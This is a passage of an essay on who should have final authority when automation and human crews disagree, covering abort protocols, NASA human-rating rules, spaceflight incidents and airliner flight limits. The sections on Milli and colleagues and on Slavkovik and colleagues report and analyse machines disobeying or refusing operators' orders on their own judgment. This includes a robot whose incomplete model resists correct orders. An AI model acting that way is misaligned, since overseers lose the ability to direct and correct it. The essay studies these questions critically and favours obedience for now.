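### How good a crew has to be

The invented leak alarm can show how reliable a crew must be before it should be able to cancel an abort. After the first alarm, the chance of a real leak (*p*) is 17% and the relative harm of continuing through one (*C*) is 100, so the protocol correctly starts an abort.

Let *m* be the chance that the crew cancels the abort when the leak is real, and *c* the chance that it cancels when there is no leak. A good crew has a low *m* and a high *c*. The expected losses are:

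- system prevails: 1 − *p* = 0.83
- crew can cancel: *p* × *m* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) = 16.5*m* + 0.83(1 − *c*)

The first term for the crew is the harm from wrong cancellations, and the second is the harm from needless aborts that it lets run. Crew authority has the lower expected loss when 16.5*m* is less than 0.83*c*, or in general when

*m*/*c* < (1 − *p*)/(*pC*)

In this example the limit is about 0.05, so the crew has to be at least 20 times as likely to cancel a needless abort as a necessary one.

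| Arrangement | *m* | *c* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prevails | – | – | 0.83 |
| Crew can cancel, rarely wrongly | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Crew can cancel, wrongly in one leak in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.74 |
| Crew follows a second, independent sensor | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| Crew cancels every abort | 1 | 1 | 16.5 |

The crews in the second and third rows are equally good at spotting false alarms. The crew in the third row would stop 90% of real leaks from turning into disasters, but it would still do about twice as much harm as a system that nobody could cancel.

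These figures leave out any loss from aborting when the leak is real. The crew would lose its trip to the Moon whether or not the leak was real, but counting that loss as 1 in both cases raises the limit only from 0.050 to 0.051. The omission matters more if the abort is itself dangerous. If aborting with a real leak did half as much harm as continuing, the limit would double to about 0.10, because wrongly cancelling the abort would then add only half as much harm.

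The criterion can also be applied by treating the crew's command as one more sensor reading. The crew should prevail if, given its wish to cancel, the chance of a leak is below the trigger threshold of about 1%. When that wish is the system's only new information, the chance is 0.4% for the crew in the second row and 2.2% for the crew in the third, so only the second-row crew should prevail.

A crew therefore needs information the system lacks. If the cabin display shows data from the same faulty sensor that set off the alarm, the crew will be about as likely to cancel in a real emergency as in a false alarm, and *m*/*c* will approach 1. The crew must also be more reliable when the system has stronger evidence. If two independent sensors had both detected a leak, the probability of a leak would be 97.5% and the limit on *m*/*c* would be about 0.00026, a level of reliability no crew could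 demonstrate.

The same crew can pass the test in one situation and fail it in another. It might achieve the figures in the second row with 15 minutes to compare pressure and temperature, but only those in the third row with 30 seconds. This is the case for moving authority when *m*/*c* crosses the limit. Designers would have to estimate *m* and *c* for each situation beforehand, because real leaks are far too rare for them to measure these values in flight.

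When an emergency leaves little time to act, what the system does if the crew doesn't respond may matter more than who has final authority. Suppose the crew in the second row fails to reach a decision after one alarm in ten. If the abort goes ahead unless the crew vetoes it, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale, the expected loss rises only from 0.41 to 0.46. If the abort needs the crew's approval, as at level 5, the expected loss rises to 2.03, which is worse than having no crew involvement at all.

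### Obedience and autonomy advantage

The calculation compares a system that always gives way to the crew with one that never does. A more capable system might obey some orders and refuse others. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this would be better for the person giving the orders. The paper deals with a robot that learns from experience, not one with a scripted response.

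In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is. At each step the person orders an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's aims, and then obeys or does something else. The paper defines two quantities:

- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot can expect to achieve by acting on its own choice instead of following the order.

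A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, meaning that it does no better than the person's orders. It can do better only if it sometimes disobeys them.

The main theorem is that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational, meaning that the person always orders the best available action. With a rational person, the robot can rule out any set of aims under which one of the orders so far would have been a mistake. The latest order is the best action under every set that remains, so the robot cannot improve on it. If the person sometimes orders the wrong thing, a robot that starts with a suitable model will gradually learn the person's aims well enough to recognise bad orders. Less rational people eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn their aims because their orders are less informative.

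The theorem assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, so it doesn't settle the matter against crew authority, even though nobody is rational in this sense. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the considerations that the person cared about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations was much safer. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that simply followed orders.

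Suppose a crew cancels an abort because an injured crewmate would not survive the rough return to Earth. If the system's model includes cabin pressure and mission success but not injuries, it will classify the order as an error. The more confident the model is, the more firmly the system will resist the order, even though the crew is right.

The paper offers a partial remedy. The robot obeys all of the first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been its only evidence of what the human wants. A robot that takes the right considerations into account should agree with nearly all of them on this test. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This worked in simulations, but a crew facing a leak can't be expected to give ten practice orders first. Milli and colleagues sensibly conclude that robots should eventually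 decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

The model also does not match most disputes over emergency protocols. In the model, the person and the robot see the same state of the world, and the robot is uncertain only about what the person wants. After a leak alarm, however, everyone wants to survive, and the dispute is about whether air is escaping.

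### When to switch control

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats transfers of authority as actions with their own costs. In its model, either a person or an automatic controller flies the vehicle, never both at once, and both aim to keep the total cost low. The switching rule is a formula that engineers can work out in advance, so it is closer to a scripted rule than to a learned model.

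While the automatic controller is flying, the quantities that matter are:

- *D*, the expected future cost that the team would save if the person were flying instead
- *h*, the cost to the person of taking over, such as the mental effort
- *a*, the cost on the automatic side of arranging a handover
- *q*, the person's "override propensity", or the chance that the person actually takes over when an override is called for and the controller has not asked for one

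Leaving the controller in charge has a net benefit of zero. An override has an average net benefit of *qD* − *h*. An agreed handover is certain to happen, so its net benefit is *D* − *h* − *a*. An override is therefore better than doing nothing if *D* is above *h*/*q*, and a handover is better than an override if *D* is above *a*/(1 − *q*). An override is the best of the three only when *D* is between these limits, which is possible only if *q* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*).

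With the paper's test values of *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, that minimum is 0.6. For an attentive person with *q* = 0.7, the controller should stay in charge while *D* is below 0.43, the person should override between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handover above 0.67. If *q* is only 0.3, the team should not count on an override, and the costs favour a handover as soon as *D* exceeds *h* + *a*, or 0.5. Banik and Hovakimyan describe the controller as staying in charge until *D* reaches *h*/*q*, which here would be 1.0 and is too late by their own costs.

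When the pilot is flying, control passes to the automation only if both agree. The paper therefore leaves final authority with the pilot, as Billings does, and optimises only the timing of the transfer. A protocol built this way could not take control from a pilot about to hit the ground unless the pilot agreed.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that could move only up and down and had to descend to a set height within three seconds. The "person" was a second controller that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. Its override propensity followed a fixed pattern: 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. The average results over 1,000 runs were:

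| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Share of time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always automatic | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The new rule cost 6% less than constant human control and 11% less than constant automatic control. The paper's conclusion gives these savings as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results. The most useful finding may be in the last row, which shows that calling in the human whenever the error passed a fixed limit was worse than never switching. The fixed limit did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would respond.

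No real person took part, and the simulated one could take control within a tenth of a second. The paper proposes estimating *q* for real operators by counting how often they have overridden the controller in the past. That could work for a drone operator who does the same job every day, but an emergency protocol on a spacecraft may activate once in a crew's career, or never, which would leave few or no past overrides to count.

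### Responsible non-compliance

So far the question has been who is more likely to be right. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask as well who will bear the risk. It is a position paper, with no tests. It argues that an intelligent machine should be able to refuse an order, provided that it gives reasons and that people can overrule some of its refusals. Which refusals they can overrule depends on the reason:

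| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to others or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has more important work | In an emergency |

The distinction between risks to the user and risks to others rests on consent. People can accept a danger to themselves, but an operator cannot accept one on behalf of the workers near an industrial robot. Anyone who overrules a system's refusal must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

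The paper's examples show how hard it is to decide who should prevail. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate danger to the user with a medical robot that refuses a risky operation the surgeon considers necessary, but the surgeon is the user and the patient bears the risk. They also describe a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross the road as a car runs a red light. They write that the owner should have no choice, although their table lets the user overrule the machine when the danger is to the user.

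The guide dog example makes more sense if consent requires knowledge. The owner does not know about the car and so has not accepted the risk of being hit. Similarly, astronauts who cancel an abort because they think the alarm is false have not accepted the danger of a leak, and whether they should prevail depends on *m*/*c*. A crew accepts a risk for itself only if it believes the leak may be real and wants to go on anyway.

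After the single leak alarm, such a crew would have to believe that *C* is about five or less, a value better suited to a spacecraft with nobody on board. Most people would not value their lives so little. But a crew on its way to rescue others might, and engineers who had years earlier set *C* at 100 could not have known about the rescue. If the risk falls only on the people on board, then by the argument from consent, their value of *C* should replace the engineers'.

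Usually, however, several people are on board and one of them gives the order. On a flight like Artemis II, a commander who cancels an abort also puts three crewmates at risk. If they are "others" in the paper's sense, the commander can never overrule the system's refusal, and the permission to accept danger is useless on any ship with more than one person. It is more reasonable to let the crew accept the risk jointly, either on the spot or by agreeing before launch to let the commander decide. Accepting liability adds little, since a commander who is wrong about a leak may not survive to be held liable.

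Consent is simpler when the danger falls on outsiders, because an operator who cancels a chemical plant's shutdown after a gas alarm cannot accept the danger on the neighbours' behalf. But a flat ban on overriding the system in such cases goes too far, because the system may be wrong about the danger. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous machines make mistakes. If the operator has good evidence that the gas detector is broken, the neighbours' consent is not the issue. The higher *C* for a populated area should make the standard for cancelling much stricter, but an operator with strong enough independent evidence could still meet it.

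## What spacecraft crews may override

NASA has settled many of these questions in advance for its own crewed spacecraft in NASA-STD-8719.29, a technical standard for "human-rating", the process of making a spacecraft safe enough to carry people (NASA, 2023). NASA copied the requirements unchanged from an older directive and plans to revise them later for missions to the Moon and Mars and for its newer partnerships with companies. The requirements do not distinguish between scripted rules and learned models.

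### The right to override

Under paragraph 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophic event. An event is catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables someone on board, or if it is an unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could do so. The right belongs to people on board who have trained to operate the spacecraft, not to passengers with no duties.

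The exception covers only overrides that would themselves cause a disaster. For example, if the crew switches off the automatic steering while an escape motor is pulling the capsule away from a rocket, the capsule could tumble and break up, so designers may block that override. But when the crew cancels an abort after a cabin-leak alarm, nothing dangerous happens at that moment, and if the crew dies, the leak is the cause. On the most natural reading, the crew may therefore cancel that abort even when the leak is real.

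A broader reading would forbid the crew to cancel any abort it really needs. Applying it would require someone to know whether the emergency was real, which is usually what the crew and the system disagree about.

NASA's rule is therefore closer to Billings's view that the crew must be in command than to Inagaki's case for the system. It does not test how well the crew can tell a false alarm from a real one. In the invented leak example, even the crew that did more harm than a system nobody could cancel would have the right to override. The programme's managers and NASA's technical authorities, who oversee safety independently of the programme, are the people who could take a crew's reliability into account. They decide before the flight how to implement the rule and record the decision in a certification plan.

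The rule doesn't specify how long an override must last, but NASA defines overriding as taking precedence over the system's control functions. Software that restarts a cancelled abort a second later would hardly satisfy that definition.

Paragraph 4.4.1 requires more generally that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission, would prevent a catastrophe or would prevent an abort. Preventing an abort is therefore reason enough to give the crew control, even if the abort would be safe. NASA accepts that nobody could work the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, so it allows a throttle that moves several valves at once.

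These rules exist partly because it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, so NASA requires some means of limiting the damage if it does. This reason alone doesn't justify requiring a person, since the Space Shuttle's independently programmed fifth computer served a similar purpose. NASA also expects automation to operate without people. Functions that keep the crew alive must work without help from Earth, and in its software handbook NASA tells designers to consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated.

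### Why a menu is not manual control

Paragraph 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. In automatic steering, navigation calculates where the spacecraft is, guidance calculates a path to the target, and flight control fires the engines and thrusters to follow that path. Manual control lets the crew fly any path the flight control system can follow. At a minimum, the crew's commands must bypass guidance and go straight to flight control. The most robust design gives the crew an independent flight control system, which also lets them steer if the main one fails.

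NASA explicitly rejects designs that limit the crew to choices offered by the guidance system. For example, a lander's navigation software might overestimate its altitude by 50 metres. If the guidance system then offers three landing sites, all three descents will depend on the same wrong altitude, and the lander will hit the ground too fast whichever site the commander picks. A menu lets the crew avoid a bad option, but it doesn't help with an error that affects every option. It also can't include a manoeuvre that engineers never thought of.

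The Apollo lunar module offered both kinds of control. The commander could shift the computer's landing point by clicking his hand controller, while the computer kept guiding the lander. He could also set the lander's tilt and rate of descent while the computer controlled the throttle. This was manual control in NASA's sense, even though the computer carried out part of it.

The crew also needs to see what it is doing. NASA warns that manual control is unsafe without tools such as displays, instruments, video and windows. If every display takes its altitude from the faulty navigation software, the commander in the example may crash even with full manual control. NASA also sets a standard for how well the spacecraft must handle.

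The main exception to the requirement for manual control is the ascent through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 km). The rocket must keep its path and angle within tight limits during this phase or it may break up or overheat. A crew member steering by hand could only follow the guidance system's instructions, so manual control would add nothing. The requirement also does not apply when there is no active steering, such as when a capsule descends under parachutes.

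This exception applies to steering, not to aborts. At 50,000 feet a crew may have no way to steer the rocket but still have the right to stop an automatic abort, as long as stopping it would not cause a catastrophe.

### Who can start an abort and who can stop one

NASA's rules give the software, the crew and ground control different powers in each phase of flight. In every phase, the crew may not override automation if switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

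| Phase | Software | Crew | Ground control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pad and lower atmosphere | Must start an abort if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically | Can start an abort or override an automatic one, but may be unable to steer | Can start an abort |
| Rest of the ascent | Same | Can also steer by hand | Can start an abort |
| Earth orbit, the trip to the Moon and lunar orbit | Must support a return without help from Earth | Can steer by hand and override automation | Has remote control where the mission needs it, or where it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort |
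| Lunar descent | Must support an abort without help from Earth | Can steer by hand and override automation | Same, but with a radio delay |

During ascent, the software has to act by itself because a failing rocket leaves little time. But the crew and ground control must each be able to start an abort too, because they are likely to have more data than the automatic system. NASA justifies requiring an abort system by citing three catastrophic failures of crewed vehicles on the pad or during ascent, one involving a Space Shuttle and two involving Soyuz. Both Soyuz crews survived because they had an abort system. The count is out of date, since another Soyuz rocket failed in October 2018 and an automatic abort saved the two people on board.

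Letting any of three parties start an abort resembles the "any one of three" voting rule, which misses few emergencies but produces more false alarms. If each party independently started a needless abort on one launch in 1,000, together they would start about three per 1,000 launches. The crew's right to override the software reduces that number. The standard doesn't settle whether the crew may also cancel an abort that ground control has started, because paragraph 4.4.2 applies to automation.

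Paragraph 4.4.2 also does not give ground control the right to stop an automatic abort. Controllers may still have that power, because they must have remote control wherever it would prevent an abort.

NASA requires spacecraft operating away from Earth to be able to abort "autonomously", which it defines as without help from Earth, so the crew can still take part. The goal for a lunar descent is to make an abort possible at every moment, but each programme decides how much of the descent to cover. The standard contains only a placeholder for the ascent from the Moon.

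The crew also has authority over other vehicles. When an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvres near a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to tell it to stop, continue or back away. Astronauts on the Moon must be able to send an uncrewed lander descending near them any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Accidental commands

A control that is easy to reach in an emergency is also easy to press by accident. Paragraph 4.3.3 requires a spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by any operator, including a ground controller, without a catastrophe, even after any single system failure. A crew usually needs an abort only when something has already failed, so a design would not comply if someone could cancel the abort by bumping a button.

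Designers can put a cover over the button or require two separate actions. If accidental presses happened in one emergency in 1,000 and were independent of each other, two would happen in only one emergency in a million. But the second action takes time, which the crew of a failing rocket may not have.

A cover keeps a crew from pressing a button by accident, but a crew that wrongly believes an alarm is false will lift the cover and press the button on purpose.

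### Destroying a rocket with people on board

Many rockets carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the rocket strays towards populated areas, destroying the rocket if necessary. Officers on the ground traditionally sent the command, but on-board software that follows scripted rules is gradually replacing them. This protocol protects people outside the rocket but may endanger those inside.

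If a crewed rocket has a destruct system, NASA requires the spacecraft to start an abort automatically as soon as it receives the destruct command. The explosion must then be delayed long enough for the crew to get away. Each programme decides whether the abort begins with the command that arms the explosives or the one that fires them.

The delay can increase the risk to people on the ground. A rocket heading towards a town at 1 km per second will travel another 3 km during a three-second delay. Engineers therefore have to trigger the destruct sequence 3 km earlier, or the delay will reduce the town's safety margin. Under the argument from consent, the crew can't accept that risk on the town's behalf.

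NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that flight termination software written for uncrewed rockets is unsuitable for crewed ones without changes. With nobody on board, the worst error is to let a stray rocket fly on, so designers prefer a faulty system to destroy the rocket rather than do nothing. A single unrecoverable software error can be enough to destroy an uncrewed rocket, but on a crewed flight, no single fault must be able to destroy the vehicle.

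The bulletin, which draws on a study of the only autonomous termination system that the US Space Force has approved, tells designers to consider whether people should be able to monitor, command or override such a system during launch. This provision is weaker than the crew's right to override an abort. It should be weaker, because a crew that could block the destruct command indefinitely would be deciding how much danger people on the ground must accept.

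### Gemini 6A

On 12 December 1965, Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford were on the launch pad in Gemini 6A when their rocket's engines lit and shut down just over a second later. An electrical plug had dropped out of the rocket's base too early, which started the cabin clock as if the rocket had lifted off. If the engines stopped after liftoff, the crew was supposed to eject, because a fully fuelled rocket that had risen even slightly would fall back and explode. Schirra had felt no movement and did not pull the ejection handle. The rocket was still on the pad, and it launched successfully three days later.

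The automatic system had shut down the engines, but only the crew could start an ejection. Schirra therefore declined to follow a written rule rather than overriding automation. He did so because his own sense of motion contradicted the clock, much as a normal reading from a second, independent sensor can contradict a leak alarm.

Ejecting was also dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 20% chance of killing the crew, while staying in a rocket that had left the pad meant certain death. Ejecting would then have been safer only if the chance that the rocket had lifted off was above 20%. The clock alone might have justified believing that, but not when combined with the absence of any movement.

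Under today's rules, the software would start the abort. If it relied only on the plug, it could have ejected both men from a sound rocket before Schirra had time to think, and nobody can cancel an ejection once it has started. A right to cancel an abort therefore gives the crew little protection on the pad. A better trigger, such as one that also requires a motion sensor to detect liftoff, would protect them more.

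### STS-51-F

The Space Shuttle flight STS-51-F, on 29 July 1985, involved a timely override. Almost six minutes after launch, Challenger's computers shut down the healthy centre engine because both of its temperature sensors had failed and falsely indicated that a turbopump was overheating. The other two engines could still carry Challenger to orbit, though a lower one than planned.

About two minutes later, a sensor of the same kind failed on the right engine, and the reading from that engine's other sensor began to approach the shutdown limit. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, recommended that the crew inhibit further automatic shutdowns. The crew did so, the engine kept running, and Challenger reached orbit.

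A second shutdown could have cost the crew their lives. The invented leak example counted a needless activation as 1 and an ignored emergency as *C*. If a needless activation costs *N* instead, the rule becomes:

act if *p* > *N*/(*N* + *C*)

Suppose letting a dangerously hot engine keep running does 100 units of harm. With all three engines running, a needless shutdown might do 1 unit of harm, so the computer should shut the engine down if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. With one engine already off, a needless shutdown might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 33%. The evidence of a real fault was also weaker than it would have been at launch, because three sensors of the same type had already failed on that flight, making a fourth false reading much more plausible.

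Paragraph 4.4.2 would clearly allow this inhibit, since setting the switch did not disturb the flight. But the case supports a partnership between crew and ground more than crew authority alone, because a controller in Houston interpreted the sensor data and the crew set the switch. Her advice would have arrived too late if communication had been delayed by several minutes.

The inhibit also removed the protection against a real fault. If the turbopump had been overheating, the engine might have exploded. The crew accepted that risk for the short time the engines still had to run, which was sensible because the sensors had become less reliable than the engines.

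### Starliner's docking

On 6 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Several of its small manoeuvring thrusters performed poorly, and the scripted flight software stopped using five of the 28. Close to the station, Starliner temporarily could not fully control its movement. Wilmore took over manually. Ground controllers next tested the thrusters and brought four of the five back into use, and Starliner then docked automatically.

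In *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, Tribou credits manual control with helping the astronauts counter the failed thrusters. It helped them hold the capsule steady but could not restore the thrusters. The pilot uses a hand controller to command a movement, but the flight control software still chooses which thrusters to fire. If the software has ruled out too many thrusters, the pilot can't make some movements.

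A spacecraft could therefore comply with paragraph 4.5.1 and still leave its pilot helpless. The crew could fly any path within the flight control system's capability, but the software would have reduced that capability. Paragraph 4.4.2 addresses this because it also covers automatic configuration changes, such as removing a thruster from use. The decisive override on Starliner was of an automatic configuration change, and people on the ground carried it out.

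As with the space station pump in 2013, the software responded to a real fault in one component without accounting for what the whole vehicle needed. Stopping one weak thruster is sensible when there are plenty of others. Stopping a fifth is much more dangerous, but a rule applied to each thruster separately doesn't reflect that difference.

NASA later placed the flight in its most serious category of mishap. It cited the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage, in a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *NASA reclassifies Starliner crew flight as a Class A mishap*. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural breakdowns. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), Boeing's propulsion system had operated outside its qualified limits, and NASA had supervised the company too lightly to understand the spacecraft well enough to certify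 it. Engineers were still investigating the direct causes of the thruster failures.

These findings limit how much credit the override rules deserve. Wilmore and the controllers saved a docking that should not have been at risk, and nobody could have written the right thruster rule without knowing how the thrusters behaved when hot.

### The Starship lunar lander

NASA and SpaceX disagree about how much control astronauts should have over the lunar lander that SpaceX is developing from its Starship rocket. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, described the dispute in a report on 10 March 2026. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), they differed on whether SpaceX's design met the manual control requirement, and NASA's tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend".

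The inspectors were particularly concerned about the critical design review, when engineers settle a detailed design. Without an agreement by then, automation might become the only way to land, or late changes might delay the mission. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet a requirement.

SpaceX has had such a waiver before, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. NASA still certified the capsule for human flight in 2020, and Tribou reports that all its dockings with the station have been autonomous. Crew Dragon still had manual controls, and the crew of its first piloted flight tested steering by touchscreen. But SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version before it carried people, and it will have no comparable experience with the lunar lander.

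Accounts of the audit don't include SpaceX's reasons, but there is a serious case for automation. Manual controls add complexity, and according to NASA's own standard, extra backup systems can make a spacecraft less safe overall. The crew may also be poorly prepared to use manual controls. The US Government Accountability Office has warned that delays could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on the lander's controls, according to *The Mars Tax*, an essay in The Space Review that argues against using Starship as a lander.

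A pilot with manual control would be a valuable backup during a Moon landing if they could see a boulder or slope that the software had misjudged. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that the Moon's south pole has slopes of up to 20 degrees, while NASA wants the lander to tilt no more than 8 degrees. The lander, Starship, is 171 feet (52 metres) tall and could tip over, and NASA has no way to rescue a stranded crew.

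Crews used backup manual controls on all six Apollo landings, according to the inspectors cited in The Space Review. This shows that trained pilots can land on the Moon by hand, but not that the automatic system would have crashed all six times. Apollo's computer also could not detect boulders, so the pilots had to look for them, a job that modern sensors may do well.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. It applies whether the landing software is scripted or learned. Let *a* be the chance that an automatic landing would crash if nobody intervened, and *r* the chance that the crew would save such a landing. Let *w* be the chance that the crew takes over from a landing that was going well, and *k* the chance that it then crashes. Manual control prevents more crashes than it causes if

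*a* × *r* > (1 − *a*) × *w* × *k*

Suppose the crew saves half of the bad landings (*r*), takes over one good landing in five (*w*), and crashes 2% of the good landings it takes over (*k*). Manual control is then worthwhile if the automatic system would crash on more than about one landing in 126. Better training raises *r* and lowers *w* and *k*, which makes manual control worthwhile even with more reliable automation.

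SpaceX could therefore justify a waiver with strong evidence that its automatic landings almost never fail. Flight tests alone can't provide that evidence by 2028. NASA requires an uncrewed landing first, but a lander that crashed half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing that one test. The uncrewed lander will also differ in weight from the crewed one, because it doesn't have to carry life-support equipment, airlocks or an elevator. SpaceX would need about 376 successful landings in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 126 would fail. Simulations can add evidence, to the extent that engineers can trust them.

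With so little flight evidence, NASA has good reason to insist on manual control for the first landings. SpaceX's design meets the minimum in paragraph 4.5.1 if the astronauts can set the lander's tilt and rate of descent through the flight computer, as Apollo commanders did, and have the displays or windows they need to fly it safely. It fails if they can only choose between landing sites or press an abort button.

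NASA agreed to the inspectors' recommendation to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement with SpaceX as unresolved. New Space Economy gives August 2026 as the planned date of the critical design review, but NASA does not appear to have announced a settlement or waiver since then.

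The first landing, Artemis IV, is due in 2028. In October 2026, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was preparing to recommend that the agency re-examine its plans for the mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA will wait for test results before choosing between Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Choosing Blue Moon would not automatically solve the problem of manual control, because Blue Origin had yet to make key decisions about it when the inspectors reported in March.

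## What pilots may override

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, disagree about whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. Both install scripted software with limits that guard against stalling the aircraft or rolling it too far. Pilots can't exceed those limits on an Airbus in normal operation, but they can on a Boeing if they push hard enough on the controls.

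### Hard and soft limits

These limits apply to fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus introduced them on the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms for cars, Airbus chose hard protection and Boeing chose soft.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 67 degrees at most | Beyond about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold it there |
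| Stall | Pulling the stick fully back doesn't stall the aircraft | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can pull through |
| Load (1 g is normal weight) | 2.5 g at most with the flaps up | No fixed limit, though heavier controls discourage excess |

Airbus argues that a hard limit lets pilots use everything the aircraft has without hesitating. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the wing close to its maximum lift. A Boeing pilot has to find that point by feel and by listening for the stall warning. Boeing's reason is close to Billings's. The pilot is responsible for the flight and may face an emergency in which damaging the aircraft is better than losing it.

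Defenders of the Boeing view often cite China Airlines Flight 006, but the case supports Airbus at least as well. In 1985 this Boeing 747 rolled over above the Pacific and fell some 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow. Because one g of any pull only offsets gravity, a 2.5 g recovery needs roughly (5 − 1)/(2.5 − 1), or 2.7 times, as much height near the bottom of a dive. The aircraft landed with permanently bent wings, and everyone survived. But a 67-degree roll limit like Airbus's would probably have stopped the 747 from turning over.

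The landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 also supports both sides. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the A320's software limits let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risk of a stall. It also found that just before the aircraft hit the water, a damping feature in the same software kept the nose from rising as far as he commanded.

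Hard limits depend on accurate sensor data. When an Airbus's computers detect that their sensors disagree, they switch to a simpler mode that removes most of the hard limits and gives the pilot more authority. This is sensible, but the crew gets that authority when the sensors are unreliable. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection shut off. The pilot flying held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The 777 also has simpler modes for failures, and the crew can select the most basic one with a switch.

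The more dangerous case for a hard limit is a sensor fault that the computers fail to detect.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it pitched nose-down. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It lost 650 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and under three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

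The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the fault to one of the three units that supply air data to the flight computers. The unit was sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was labelling the value of one quantity as another. Some spikes showed an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, of about 50 degrees. A wing stalls at a much smaller angle, so the stall protection pushed the nose down.

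The A330 had three independent angle-of-attack readings, and two were right. For most quantities, the computers used the middle of three values, which a single faulty unit can't distort much. For angle of attack, they averaged two readings and used a filter to catch spikes. When a value jumped, the filter held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as a valid reading. The engineers had designed for a single spike and for a sensor that stayed wrong, but not for two spikes with that spacing.

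The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and the related A340. Any test programme could easily miss a fault that rare, and it doesn't show that hard limits do more harm than good. But it does show that software can block a pilot's correct response, as it did for a moment here even though the captain's control was working.

The pilot of the Qantas A330 could not cancel the protection directly. His crew could have removed the bad data by switching off the faulty unit, but they had no procedure for doing so. Airbus soon issued one. On 27 December 2008, the same kind of fault occurred on another Qantas A330, and its crew switched off the unit and returned to Perth without a pitch-down. Airbus later also rewrote the data filter.

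That solution also worked in November 2014, when two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the two matching readings, rejected the correct third one, and lowered the nose until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The crew steadied it by holding the stick back. They then consulted technicians on the ground and switched off an air data unit, which put the aircraft in the simpler mode without the protection. A month later, European regulators told all crews of similar aircraft how to do this.

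In both incidents the override switch controlled the sensor, not the protocol. Such a switch works well if the crew knows about it and has enough altitude to use it. If the Lufthansa crew had been 500 feet above the ground, they would have had no time to consult anyone.

### The 737 MAX

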